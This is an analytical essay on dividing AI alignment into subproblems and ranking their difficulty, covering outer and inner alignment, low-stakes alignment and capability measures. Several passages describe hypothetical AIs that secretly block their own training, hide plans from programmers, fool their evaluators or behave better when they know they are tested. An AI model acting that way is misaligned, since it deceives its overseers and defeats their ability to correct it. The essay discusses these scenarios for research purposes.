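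A reward also doesn't have to resemble the goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the goal. Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't need to look like the statue. The exercises in which Mythos 5 could earn a reward only by accepting failure are another example, since Anthropic presumably doesn't want a model whose goal is to give up.

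Turner also uses humans as an example. The reward circuits in a soldier's brain helped form the values that lead him to throw himself on a grenade to save his friends, but he is not trying to trigger those circuits. By the usual definition, his loyalty is an inner alignment failure, as is most of what people value in one another. If all known human values arose this way, it is strange to insist that an AI's values must not.

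The objection refutes the claim that outer and inner alignment are both necessary. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if developers can't reliably prevent mesa-optimizers, they will need some solution to both problems. But training on an imperfect objective might still produce a model with good goals, and people ultimately care about the model.

This also explains how each half of a problem could be harder than the whole. Two teams could cross a mountain by tunnelling from opposite sides and meeting in the middle, but if there is a pass, crossing by it is easier than digging either half of the tunnel. Outer and inner alignment are likewise steps in one possible plan, so ranking them shows which part of alignment is harder only if everyone has to follow that plan.

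The objection gives much less support to the claim that alignment is easy. Turner thinks the hard problem is to predict and control how an AI generalizes from its training. This is close to what others call inner alignment, except that in Turner's version the model doesn't have to match the training objective. The human case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that imperfect rewards can produce human values in a human brain during a human childhood, and people with those values have often treated less powerful people badly.

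The version of the division that Turner criticizes is also stricter than some others. He takes the two-step plan from an interview with Christiano. Christiano would ideally like an objective that captures exactly what people want, but he asks only for one that does so "well enough to be getting on with". A company could meet that standard with a score that detects most dishonest bookkeeping, as long as its agent doesn't search hard for the kinds the score misses.

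Turner points out that researchers have failed to write an objective that would be safe for a powerful AI to optimize, even for trivial tasks such as duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Soares could take this as support for the view that directing an AI at any goal is harder than choosing one. Turner takes it mainly as evidence against trying to direct AIs by giving them an objective to optimize. If either of them is right, the complexity of human values is not the main obstacle, and people can't judge how hard a goal is to specify by how complicated it is.

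### Where the AI begins and ends

The labels also depend on what one counts as the AI. Some critics say this makes the classification arbitrary, because anyone can put a harmless shell around a dangerous AI and call the whole thing the AI. Doing so relabels an outer failure as an inner one without changing the danger.

Suppose developers rewarded the bookkeeping agent for the company's bank balance, and it learned to pursue that. This is plainly an outer failure. Now suppose the company puts the agent inside a program that passes its work along, writes "keep honest books" in the program's specification, and calls the result its accounting system. The system's stated objective is fine, but the agent inside it is pursuing a different one.

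A defender of the original definitions can reasonably reply that the base objective is whatever the training process used to choose the weights. Nobody used "keep honest books" to choose them, so it isn't the base objective, and the failure is still one of outer alignment. On this view, the confusion arises only when people mistake the stated goal for the base objective.

But the reply works less well when the surrounding parts are themselves trained, as they often are. For example, the reward model is trained to predict people's rankings. Suppose the people ranked everything correctly, but the reward model gives high scores to an unusual kind of bad answer that was missing from its training data, and the main model learns to produce such answers. Someone who treats the reward model as the objective will call this an outer failure, because the objective was wrong. Someone who treats the people's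 rankings as the objective, and the reward model as part of the system that learns from them, will call it an inner failure, because the objective was right and the system generalized badly. Both views are reasonable, and the repair may well be the same under either, perhaps collecting more rankings of unusual answers, but the first view counts it as progress on outer alignment and the second as progress on inner alignment.

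The boundary is still harder to draw when an AI takes part in its own training. The original division assumes that the training process is separate from the model it shapes. But if a Claude model ranks responses for training its successors, and its rankings favour a slightly wrong goal it has learned, an inner failure in the first model becomes an outer failure in the next.

This much is manageable, because one can still apply the labels to each model separately. The division breaks down more completely if a model judges or alters its own training during that training, since its goals then help determine the objective that is supposed to shape them. In an extreme case Turner notes, a superintelligent AI that did not want to change could secretly stop its training from having any effect, after which improving the reward would achieve nothing.

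### What a subproblem is good for

In an online discussion about how to arrange the parts of alignment, one researcher proposed that each subproblem should involve only a few components of the system, and ideally just one. In today's systems, these components include the training data, the training objective, the learning algorithm, the network's architecture and its initial weights. Outer alignment would ideally concern only the objective, and inner alignment only the algorithm, the architecture and the initial weights, so that people could solve the two independently. The problem of the agent that seeks red things doesn't meet this standard, because one of the easiest fixes is to add some blue doors to the training data, which is not part of either subproblem.

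Another participant replied that subproblems can be useful even if their solutions never fit together, and gave the example of logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Scott Garrabrant, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization, listed several properties that such a method should have. He first invented methods that had one property each, then methods that combined more of them, and finally a method that had them all. The final method doesn't have a separate part for each property, but the early attempts helped because they showed that each property was achievable and suggested ways to achieve it.

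This is a good defence of working on outer or inner alignment alone, though the participant who made it agreed that cleaner subproblems would be better still. It doesn't justify ranking the two by difficulty. Even if we knew how long Garrabrant spent on each property, we couldn't tell how much that property added to the effort of finding the final method, because the method achieves them together. If alignment turns out the same way, one idea may solve both problems, and it won't make much sense to ask which was harder.

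### Dividing by what is at stake

Some researchers would rather divide alignment into situations, each containing the whole problem plus an assumption that makes it more tractable. The situations can be divided by how capable the AI is, for example. Christiano divides them by how much damage a few bad decisions can do.

*Low-stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about how the system behaves on average over a long time. If the bookkeeping agent can make only small payments and the company can correct its behaviour within a week, the situation is probably low-stakes. It is not low-stakes if a single transfer could bankrupt the company, or if the agent could take over its own training before anyone reacted.

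Christiano argues that low stakes leave developers with roughly the problem of finding a good objective. They don't have to anticipate every strange case, because when one arises they can train on it, and the mistakes made in the meantime are affordable. To state this exactly, let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of a result. The goal is for the system to do nearly as well as an aligned one, with a total shortfall of

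$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

which means at most some fixed multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. The total may grow, but the average per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*.

Suppose a decision can cost at most $50, the delay is 100 decisions, and the fixed multiple is 1. After 10,000 decisions, the bound allows an average loss of $50 per decision, which is already the maximum, so the bound is uninformative. After a million decisions, it allows $5. But the guarantee is useful only if the stakes are low. If the agent can make even one irreversible mistake costing $1 million, ρ rises to a million and the bound after a million decisions is $100,000 per decision.

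The argument for the bound divides the total shortfall into the amounts lost at each decision, assuming the system acts well from then on. If the objective measures those losses correctly, repeated training pushes down their sum. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl with no other hollows to get stuck in. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for it and says that the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

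This division is more precise than the one between outer and inner alignment, and it doesn't separate parts of one system that affect each other. It also supports one ranking by logic alone, because the low-stakes problem is a special case of alignment and so can't be harder than alignment as a whole. A step in a plan for solving alignment, by contrast, can be harder than the whole problem.

This division covers less of the problem. Christiano says he doesn't quite know how to formulate the other half, handling catastrophes. Critics add that if an AI is capable enough, running it anywhere could be catastrophic, so real situations may all be high-stakes. The division also can't be used to sort failures, because the stakes are a property of the surroundings, not of what went wrong. Ngo points out that using the division requires predicting how AI will affect the world more broadly.

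A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world in which every big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, things could get worse with each step, and each step could be too small and too obscure for anyone to object to.

### Moving the boundary without changing the work

Solving the low-stakes problem would mostly solve outer alignment only if outer alignment means finding an objective that works when developers can keep correcting it. Looking back, a commenter on Christiano's post judges that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem, and concludes that outer alignment is mostly solved too. That conclusion doesn't follow if outer alignment means finding an objective that a superintelligent AI could safely optimize without limit, because success with low stakes does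 not show that anyone is close to finding one.

Researchers define outer alignment in at least two ways. One definition requires the objective to be right in every situation, while another requires it to be right only on the training data and relies on the model to generalize acceptably from there. The table uses invented figures for the work needed on a bookkeeping agent to show how the choice of definition can affect a difficulty ranking.

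| Work | Researcher-months | Objective must be right everywhere | Objective must be right on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the objective right for cases in training | 10 | Outer | Outer |
| Settling what should happen in all other cases | 30 | Outer | Inner |
| Getting the agent to pursue what it was taught | 20 | Inner | Inner |
| Total | 60 | Outer 40, inner 20 | Outer 10, inner 50 |

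Outer alignment takes twice as much work as inner alignment under the first definition, but inner alignment takes five times as much as outer under the second, even though the agent and the tasks are the same. In practice, moving the middle row could also change how much work it takes, since teaching a model to generalize well is different work from writing a complete objective. But the order can reverse even if the amount of work in that row stays fixed.

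The ranking doesn't always reverse. If the disputed work in the middle row took only 5 researcher-months, inner alignment would be harder by both definitions, at 20 to 15 and 25 to 10. The ranking stays the same whenever the disputed work is smaller than the difference between the two undisputed amounts. It is therefore possible to defend a ranking of inner and outer alignment without settling every argument about definitions. Doing so requires an estimate of how much work is in dispute, which is difficult to make when neither problem has a known solution.

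The choice also affects comparisons between goals and capability. People who think mainly about objectives group outer and inner alignment together, as two steps towards a model with the right goals, and treat capability separately. People who think mainly about generalization group inner alignment with capability, since both concern whether what a model learned in training carries over to new situations. Using the figures in the last column, the first grouping puts all 60 researcher-months under goals, while the second puts 10 under goals and groups 50 with capability.

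## Defining difficulty when one problem's cost depends on another

Even with agreement on which work belongs to which problem, the amount of work a problem requires can depend on what people have already done.

The conditional difficulty of a problem is how hard it is given a stated level of capability and a stated list of other problems already solved. Write d(A | k, S) for the cost of solving problem A when the system has capability k and S is the set of problems already solved. The cost could be a chance of failure or a delay, but amounts of work are the easiest to add up. Two problems A and B are separable at level k if

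$$d(A \mid k, \varnothing) = d(A \mid k, \{B\}) \quad \text{and} \quad d(B \mid k, \varnothing) = d(B \mid k, \{A\})$$

where ∅ means that neither is solved yet.

### An invented example with two orders

Suppose the company with the bookkeeping agent has to specify the agent's goals and set up oversight of its work. The figures below are invented and are in researcher-months.

| Problem | Cost if done first | Cost once the other is solved |
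|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals | 10 | 3 |
| Oversight | 8 | 6 |

Specifying goals becomes much easier once oversight works, because the company can start with rough instructions, see which payments look wrong and amend the instructions. Clear goals make oversight only slightly easier, because the reviewers know what to look for but still have to check the agent's work.

Goals are harder than oversight when each is treated as the first task, at 10 against 8, but oversight is harder when the other problem is already solved, at 6 against 3. Averaged over the two orders, oversight is slightly harder, at 7 against 6.5.

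To choose where to start, the company needs the total time for each order, which none of these comparisons gives. Doing goals first takes 10 + 6 = 16 months, while doing oversight first takes 8 + 3 = 11 months. The company should begin with oversight, even though it is the easier first task, because finishing it saves seven months on goals, while finishing goals saves only two months on oversight. A manager who uses the first column to pick the hardest problem and starts there will add five months of work.

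The average also hides this difference. The two averages add up to 13.5, a total that no company in the example pays.

### When a ranking needs no conditions

The unqualified claim that A is harder than B is true only if A costs more than B in every state under consideration. The simplest check is whether A's lowest cost is above B's highest. Here goals cost between 3 and 10 and oversight between 6 and 8. The range for goals extends both below and above the range for oversight, so neither problem is harder in every state.

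Adding 10 to both figures for goals makes them 20 and 13. Goals are then harder in every state, but they still depend on oversight as much as before.

A looser check compares the problems only at the same stage: the cost of each when done first, and the cost of each when done second. If goals cost 10 when done first and 7 when done second, instead of 10 and 3, they would pass this check as harder than oversight, which costs 8 and 6. But a company that did oversight first would spend 8 on oversight and 7 on goals, and might reasonably object to being told that goals were harder.

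People can also narrow the set of states they consider. If the company's insurer won't cover the agent until oversight is in place, nobody needs to consider the case in which goals come first, and oversight is harder, at 8 to 3. For a company that has solved neither problem and is choosing one to attempt, it is equally correct to say that goals are harder. These opposite rankings don't conflict as long as people state the conditions for each.

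### When neither problem can be finished first

The example assumes that the company can solve one problem without working on the other, which may be impossible. The owners may not realise that they object to squeezing small suppliers until a reviewer shows them the agent doing it. But the reviewer won't pick out those payments without some idea of what the owners object to.

In such a case, neither column can support a ranking. The costs in the first column don't exist. The costs in the second column do, but they describe a state the company is never in, because it can't completely solve one problem while the other is still open.

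The company can still start by writing rough instructions and reviewing some work, then improve the instructions and review again. Suppose each revision leaves the instructions with an error *a* times the current error in reviewing, and each improvement in reviewing leaves it with an error *b* times the current error in the instructions. A full round then multiplies both errors by *ab*. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, each round leaves 40% of the error, and about 1% remains after five rounds. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.8, each round makes the errors 20% larger, and the company will never finish by this method.

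The company's success depends on the product of *a* and *b*. Halving *a* helps as much as halving *b*, so there is no fact about which one causes the difficulty. A manager deciding how to spend a budget can still usefully ask which is cheaper to halve, but the answer applies only to the next improvement and may change once the manager has made it.

### Lewontin's wall and Simon's building

Two older ideas from outside AI help with these cases, though neither shows anything about how the parts of alignment actually depend on each other.

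The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), attacked attempts to say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each person laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. When causes interact, the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other, so the result can't be divided between them.

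Statisticians can still attribute a percentage of the variation in a population to each cause. Lewontin argued that these percentages depend on which genes and environments are common in that population, so in general they don't show how the causes work. The averages of 7 and 6.5 have the same weakness, because they give equal weight to the two orders. If two-thirds of companies started with goals, the average cost would be about 7.7 for goals and 6.7 for oversight, so goals would now be harder on average even though neither problem had changed.

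If control interacts with the other problems, Lewontin's argument counts against claims such as "60% of the difficulty of alignment lies in control". It doesn't count against comparing the effects of two changes from a stated starting point. We can also still tell when a lack of progress on one problem is holding up work on the others.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) uses a building to illustrate systems whose parts interact only weakly. The outside walls are perfectly insulated, the walls between rooms are well but imperfectly insulated, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later it is nearly even within each room, but the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

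Simon puts the rates of heat flow between cubicles into a matrix. The entries for neighbouring cubicles in the same room are large, and the entries for cubicles in different rooms are at most a small number ε. He calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by their overall state, so one thermometer per room is then enough to predict what happens.

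By analogy, people can rank two problems as if they were separable if each affects the other's cost only slightly and the gap between their costs is much larger than that effect. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, because solving oversight changes the cost of goals by 7, while the gap between the two as first tasks is 2. The analogy also suggests that a ranking might be good enough for this year's budget but fail over a decade, as small effects accumulate. It remains only an analogy, because the results apply to systems with a matrix of the right form, and nobody has measured such a matrix for a set of research problems. Simon admits that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thinks many of those in nature are.

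He also gives an example that bears on the word "solved". A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar will need about 500. In both safes, each dial's correct setting is independent of the others, but the burglar can use that independence only when the dials click.

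The cost of specifying goals "once oversight is solved" likewise assumes that somebody can tell when oversight is solved. A company that wrongly believes it has good oversight will put 3 units of work into goals that need 10. It will write rough instructions, expecting to catch the mistakes later, and will not catch them.

Simon allows for one kind of exception. Most parts of an economy are strongly linked to only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them, so it needs separate treatment. *Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on Simon's ideas, adds the example of labour unions, which affect the political process without being contained within the state. In alignment, capability may well be such an exception, since it can affect how hard both goal specification and oversight are. One option is to hold capability fixed.

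### Fixing the level of capability

In 2021 the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested that a lot of confusion about alignment arises because people have systems of different ability in mind. He distinguished between systems less capable than people, systems about as capable, and wildly superintelligent systems. Which kind of system a researcher worries about depends partly on how they expect AI to develop. Someone who expects slightly superhuman systems to take over alignment research only has to align those systems, but someone who expects AI to pass that level too quickly for this needs a method that works at any level of capability.

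Some difficulties shrink as capability grows. A superintelligent system would not fail through misunderstanding people, since by assumption it could answer any precisely stated question about human values. It could probably also explain the reasons for its beliefs and report whether any input would make it do something its owners would dislike, although getting it to answer honestly might be hard.

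Other difficulties grow as systems become more capable. A system well below human level might make plans to gain influence that nobody understands, but it would probably be too weak to carry them out unnoticed. This becomes something of a problem at human level and a clear one beyond it. A very capable system might also reason with concepts that people can't grasp. Even the best explanation a human could follow would then not be enough to check its decisions. Its owners could forbid any action that lacks a justification people can understand, but they might lose a lot of performance.

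John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the core of the problem is the same at every level. In his view, alignment fails whenever someone asks a system for something and it returns something else, although it could in some sense have done what the person wanted. This applies to both a superintelligence and a map application, and the levels differ mainly in how much harm the failure does. On this view, an issue that appears at only one level is usually not about alignment. For example, keeping an AI within familiar situations may make it safe without making it better aligned.

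Shlegeris thought this definition was reasonable but said that not everybody uses it, and that even under it there were interesting differences between levels. He seems right. Wentworth's claim is partly true by definition, since he tends to classify whatever varies with capability as something other than alignment. A problem can also stay the same in kind while its difficulty changes enormously. Multiplying two 200-digit numbers by hand is the same problem as multiplying two 2-digit numbers, but it takes far longer.

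Rohin Shah took a position between the two. He agreed with Wentworth that the core problem stays the same across levels, at least as he uses the word "alignment", but added that the solutions can change. Changing solutions matter for a ranking because the cost of a problem is the cost of a solution that works. With a weak system, a company may be able to have a person control the critical step, such as a clerk who approves every payment. This is cheap, but it stops working when the clerk can no longer tell what the payments are for.

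Shlegeris originally included harmful side effects in a list of difficulties that disappear as systems become more competent. Turner pointed out that a very capable system will probably know when it is causing side effects, but may not care. An AI that wants only to make paperclips could understand that people regard their own extinction as a side effect, and still cause it. Unsafe exploration is different, because an agent that damages itself or its prospects while exploring has its own reason to find a better way. Shlegeris agreed and removed side effects from the list.

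Greater capability by itself removes a difficulty only if the system's existing goals give it a reason to use that capability to remove it. So the effect of greater capability on the difficulty of control, for example, depends on the system's goals.

Two other participants in the discussion found further problems with reasoning about the most capable systems. One argued that a superintelligence that answers questions about human values in the way people want must already be aligned, so the supposed advantage assumes part of the solution. The other noted that a system may become able to do something dangerous before it becomes able to do it safely. Imagining a system that is extremely good at both overlooks this stage. The danger depends on how the system's power compares with its judgment as it develops, so a difficulty that is absent in the most capable systems may be greatest at intermediate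 levels of capability.

Still, a ranking that fails in general can hold at a stated level of capability. Suppose the invented costs above are for an agent about as able as a human bookkeeper. For a far more capable agent, specifying goals might cost 4 if done first and 2 if done second, because the agent can interview the owners and draft its own instructions. Oversight might cost 20 if done first and 15 if done second, because hardly anyone can follow what the agent is doing. Oversight would then be harder in every state at that level, although no ranking would hold at both levels.

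### Capability has no agreed measure

Ordinary benchmarks don't provide a standard scale for naming a level of capability, partly because models outgrow them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The problem isn't limited to old tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

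In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't run out so quickly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends comparing models by how well they predict text after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. The developer takes a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model hasn't seen and computes

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

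where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. L is called the log-perplexity or the pre-training loss, and lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural ones, a score of 0.99 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, which is equivalent to 2.1 tokens, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

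Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. In the terms used here, developers would hold capability fixed until they had made enough progress on oversight. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

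He acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement in score may mean a large improvement in ability.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

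The most damaging problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its loss stays the same. The comparison below uses OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and other reports.

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
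|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do but not the most. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's graph, though they are almost three years apart.

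The two measures can also disagree about the pace of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, METR also found that the capability index had not sped up as much.

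Kaplan next objects that a limit on loss would be easy to evade. A developer could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product by changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. This would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer could look weak on a broad index of abilities only by selling a worse product or lying.

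The remaining objection bears most directly on ranking. If developers can't improve pre-training, Kaplan expects them to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, which he thinks may be less safe because it amplifies any flaw in the rewards. He offers some evidence from four Claude models that were post-trained as a group. The models with stronger pre-training did better in automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

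As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour during tests. Four models from one company can't show what would happen under an industry-wide limit. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. But he expects monitors to improve along with the models.

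If Kaplan is even partly right, a single number can't serve as the k in d(A | k, S). Two models could have the same score on the index, one mainly through pre-training and the other mainly through reinforcement learning, and the second could have worse goals while the first was harder to monitor. Goals might then be the harder problem for the second model and oversight for the first. Kaplan would track several measures, including loss, a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That is sensible for deciding when to slow down, but it makes "the same level of capability" harder to define, because one model may be ahead on some measures and behind on others.

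For existing systems, people can avoid most of this trouble by naming the model. The claim "For Claude Fable 5.2, as released, oversight is harder than specifying goals" has a clear capability condition, whether or not it is true. Someone making a claim about superintelligence has no model to name, so they need to say what the imagined system can do and how its developers gave it those abilities.

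## Whether capable models make goals easier to specify

Some researchers have long hoped that a capable AI could do most of the specifying of its own goals. They propose indirect specification, in which developers describe a process for working out what people value and the AI carries it out, so the developers don't have to state those values directly.

### Naming a process instead of the values

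Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that no wish is safe unless it contains a whole human morality. In his example, a man's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the man has a machine that can bring about any outcome he describes. It doesn't understand English, so he asks it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a stranger's. A machine that shared all of his standards would be safe, but then he could simply ask it to do what he should wish for.

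Yudkowsky had already proposed a goal of this kind for a superintelligent AI in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act on those wishes where they agreed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses such proposals under the broader name "indirect normativity". Developers specify how to find the right standard and leave the finding to the AI, which will be better at it than they are.

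The process is attractive because it may be far shorter to describe than the values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay on whether alignment has turned out easier than people expected, Matthew Barnett quotes a 2017 passage that makes this point. According to the same passage, every formal proposal up to then had failed almost at once.

The owners of the company with the bookkeeping agent could tell it to do whatever they would approve of if they understood the accounts as well as it does. That instruction is much shorter than a list of everything they would object to, which might never end. But it is useless to an agent that can't predict what they would approve of, so they can state goals this way only if the agent is capable enough. However capable it is, people still have to decide whose approval counts and what the agent should do when the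 owners disagree.

### Bensinger's objection

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later joined Yudkowsky's institute, criticized an argument that makes specifying goals look too easy. According to the argument, an AI that can't understand the instruction "be good" is too stupid to be dangerous, and developers need only give the instruction to an AI that can understand it.

Bensinger replied that understanding an instruction doesn't make an AI want to follow it. He pictured a simple "seed" AI that would improve itself until it was superintelligent. The programmers would have to write the seed's goal while neither they nor the seed fully understood human values. The superintelligence would understand those values perfectly and know that its programmers would be horrified by what it was doing, but it would still act on the goal they wrote.

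Bensinger argued that programmers can't avoid the problem of specifying values by telling a seed AI to adopt better ones as soon as it is clever enough to work out what they are. They would have to put this instruction into code too, for a program that doesn't yet know what "better" means. They can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist yet. If they did find code that made an AI care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem.

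Bensinger also gave reasons to expect the abilities to arrive in a bad order, in which an AI could become a good programmer long before it became a good moral philosopher. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so people have strong reasons to build it, and they can improve it gradually by rewarding success. Good values help with hardly any other goal, and he thought that a half-good AI revising its own values was as likely to make them worse as better.

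Developers have built language models in a different order. A model learns language in pre-training, and post-training then shapes its goals. The model can already read the goals developers set for it, so they don't have to explain goodness to a program that understands nothing. But a model that can read an instruction may still not adopt it, and that part of the objection doesn't depend on the order. Bensinger later called some of the essay confusing or false, in particular the assumption that anyone could give an advanced AI a hand-written goal.

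### What Barnett claimed about GPT-4

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people began to argue over whether its common sense showed that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had been too pessimistic. Barnett thought it did, but for a narrower reason than others had given. He agreed that the three had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

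Barnett's claim concerned an explicit function that returns the value of an outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person would judge it. An AI can understand values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether almost any outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as the function. That would give them an adequate specification of what an AI should care about, though they would still have to get the AI to care about it.

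Barnett then argued that the institute had expected this to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used as an example the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

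### What Soares and Bensinger replied

Soares cited a warning in the abstract of the same 2016 paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act as intended. He had trouble seeing why GPT-4's moral competence should matter to someone who had given that warning. Yudkowsky later made a similar point in a note added to his essay about wishes. He wrote that the essay was about how much information human values contain, and so how much an AI would need to want, not about what it could predict or understand.

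Soares also denied that answering dilemmas was the hard part of specifying values. A model may answer correctly when asked what to do if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But developers need a concept that stays good when a superintelligence optimizes it as hard as it can, and people's verdicts on dilemmas don't determine such a concept. The goals "do what people value" and "do what people approve of" give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly. They give different answers only when something looks good but isn't, as when the AI in Turner's example fools the judge of diamonds.

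Barnett asked whether ordinary people could single out such a concept. Soares said they couldn't do so directly, or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligence, but that sufficiently careful people could specify it indirectly. His best guess was that indirection is the right general way to describe goodness to a computer. But if developers had a superintelligence consult GPT-4's idea of a human instead of actual humans, small errors in that idea could lead to large differences in what the superintelligence finally pursued.

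Barnett asked for something that people could do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it thinks of something like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially.

Bensinger asked what problem consulting an AI about human values would solve when developers could already consult a human. Barnett replied that having a function for human values in a computer was much more valuable. He has a point, because reinforcement learning may need millions of judgments, which a computer can supply faster and more cheaply than people can. But a computer that judges only as well as a person can be fooled in the same ways, and a system in training now has millions of chances to fool it.

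Bensinger also returned to a talk by Yudkowsky that Barnett had cited. In it, programmers tell an AI to produce smiles, and it suggests injecting people with heroin. They add a penalty for giving people drugs, so it looks for a way to make brains produce their own opiates, and hides the plan because it knows they would object. This AI speaks English and understands its programmers well, but a goal that works under weak optimization fails under strong optimization.

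### Knowing values, stating them and caring about them

The two sides were often talking about different things. An AI knows people's values if it can predict what they would approve of. Those values have been stated in usable form if developers have a text, a set of examples or a score that they can build into a system. An AI cares about the values if they govern what it does. GPT-4 was good evidence that models can know ordinary human values, which nobody in the exchange had doubted, but it was poor evidence about whether models care about them, as Barnett agreed.

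Barnett and Soares did disagree about whether capable models make goals easier to state, and the answer depends on what the statement is for. GPT-4 could tell a company that inventing a supplier's bid is wrong, and could write a sensible refund policy. Such statements are usable as instructions for an employee, or for an agent that already aims to do as it is asked, but may not be usable as the only thing a very powerful system tries to maximize. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand a higher standard than human moral judgment. He also thought it inconsistent with Yudkowsky's writing about wishes, where the task was to capture judgments already in the wisher's head. Soares thought a superintelligence would need the higher standard.

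Barnett seems right that one version of the problem became easier, and that the institute's writings often described that version. Bensinger partly conceded this by calling the term "value specification" confusingly vague. The institute had adopted the term in 2014 for whatever part of alignment remains once an AI can reliably maximize something simple, such as diamonds. Bensinger and his colleagues considered that part fairly small, so even a complete solution to it would not have changed their views much. Soares's views stayed largely the same for a similar reason, as he thought that pointing an AI at any target is harder than choosing the target.

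GPT-4's success is also weak evidence about how complicated values are, because, as Bensinger noted, the model learned many very complicated things. But a developer who can get values out of a model without writing them down has less reason to worry about how long a full description would be. If the complexity of values was ever an obstacle to specifying them, it is now much less of one.

### The order in which abilities arrive

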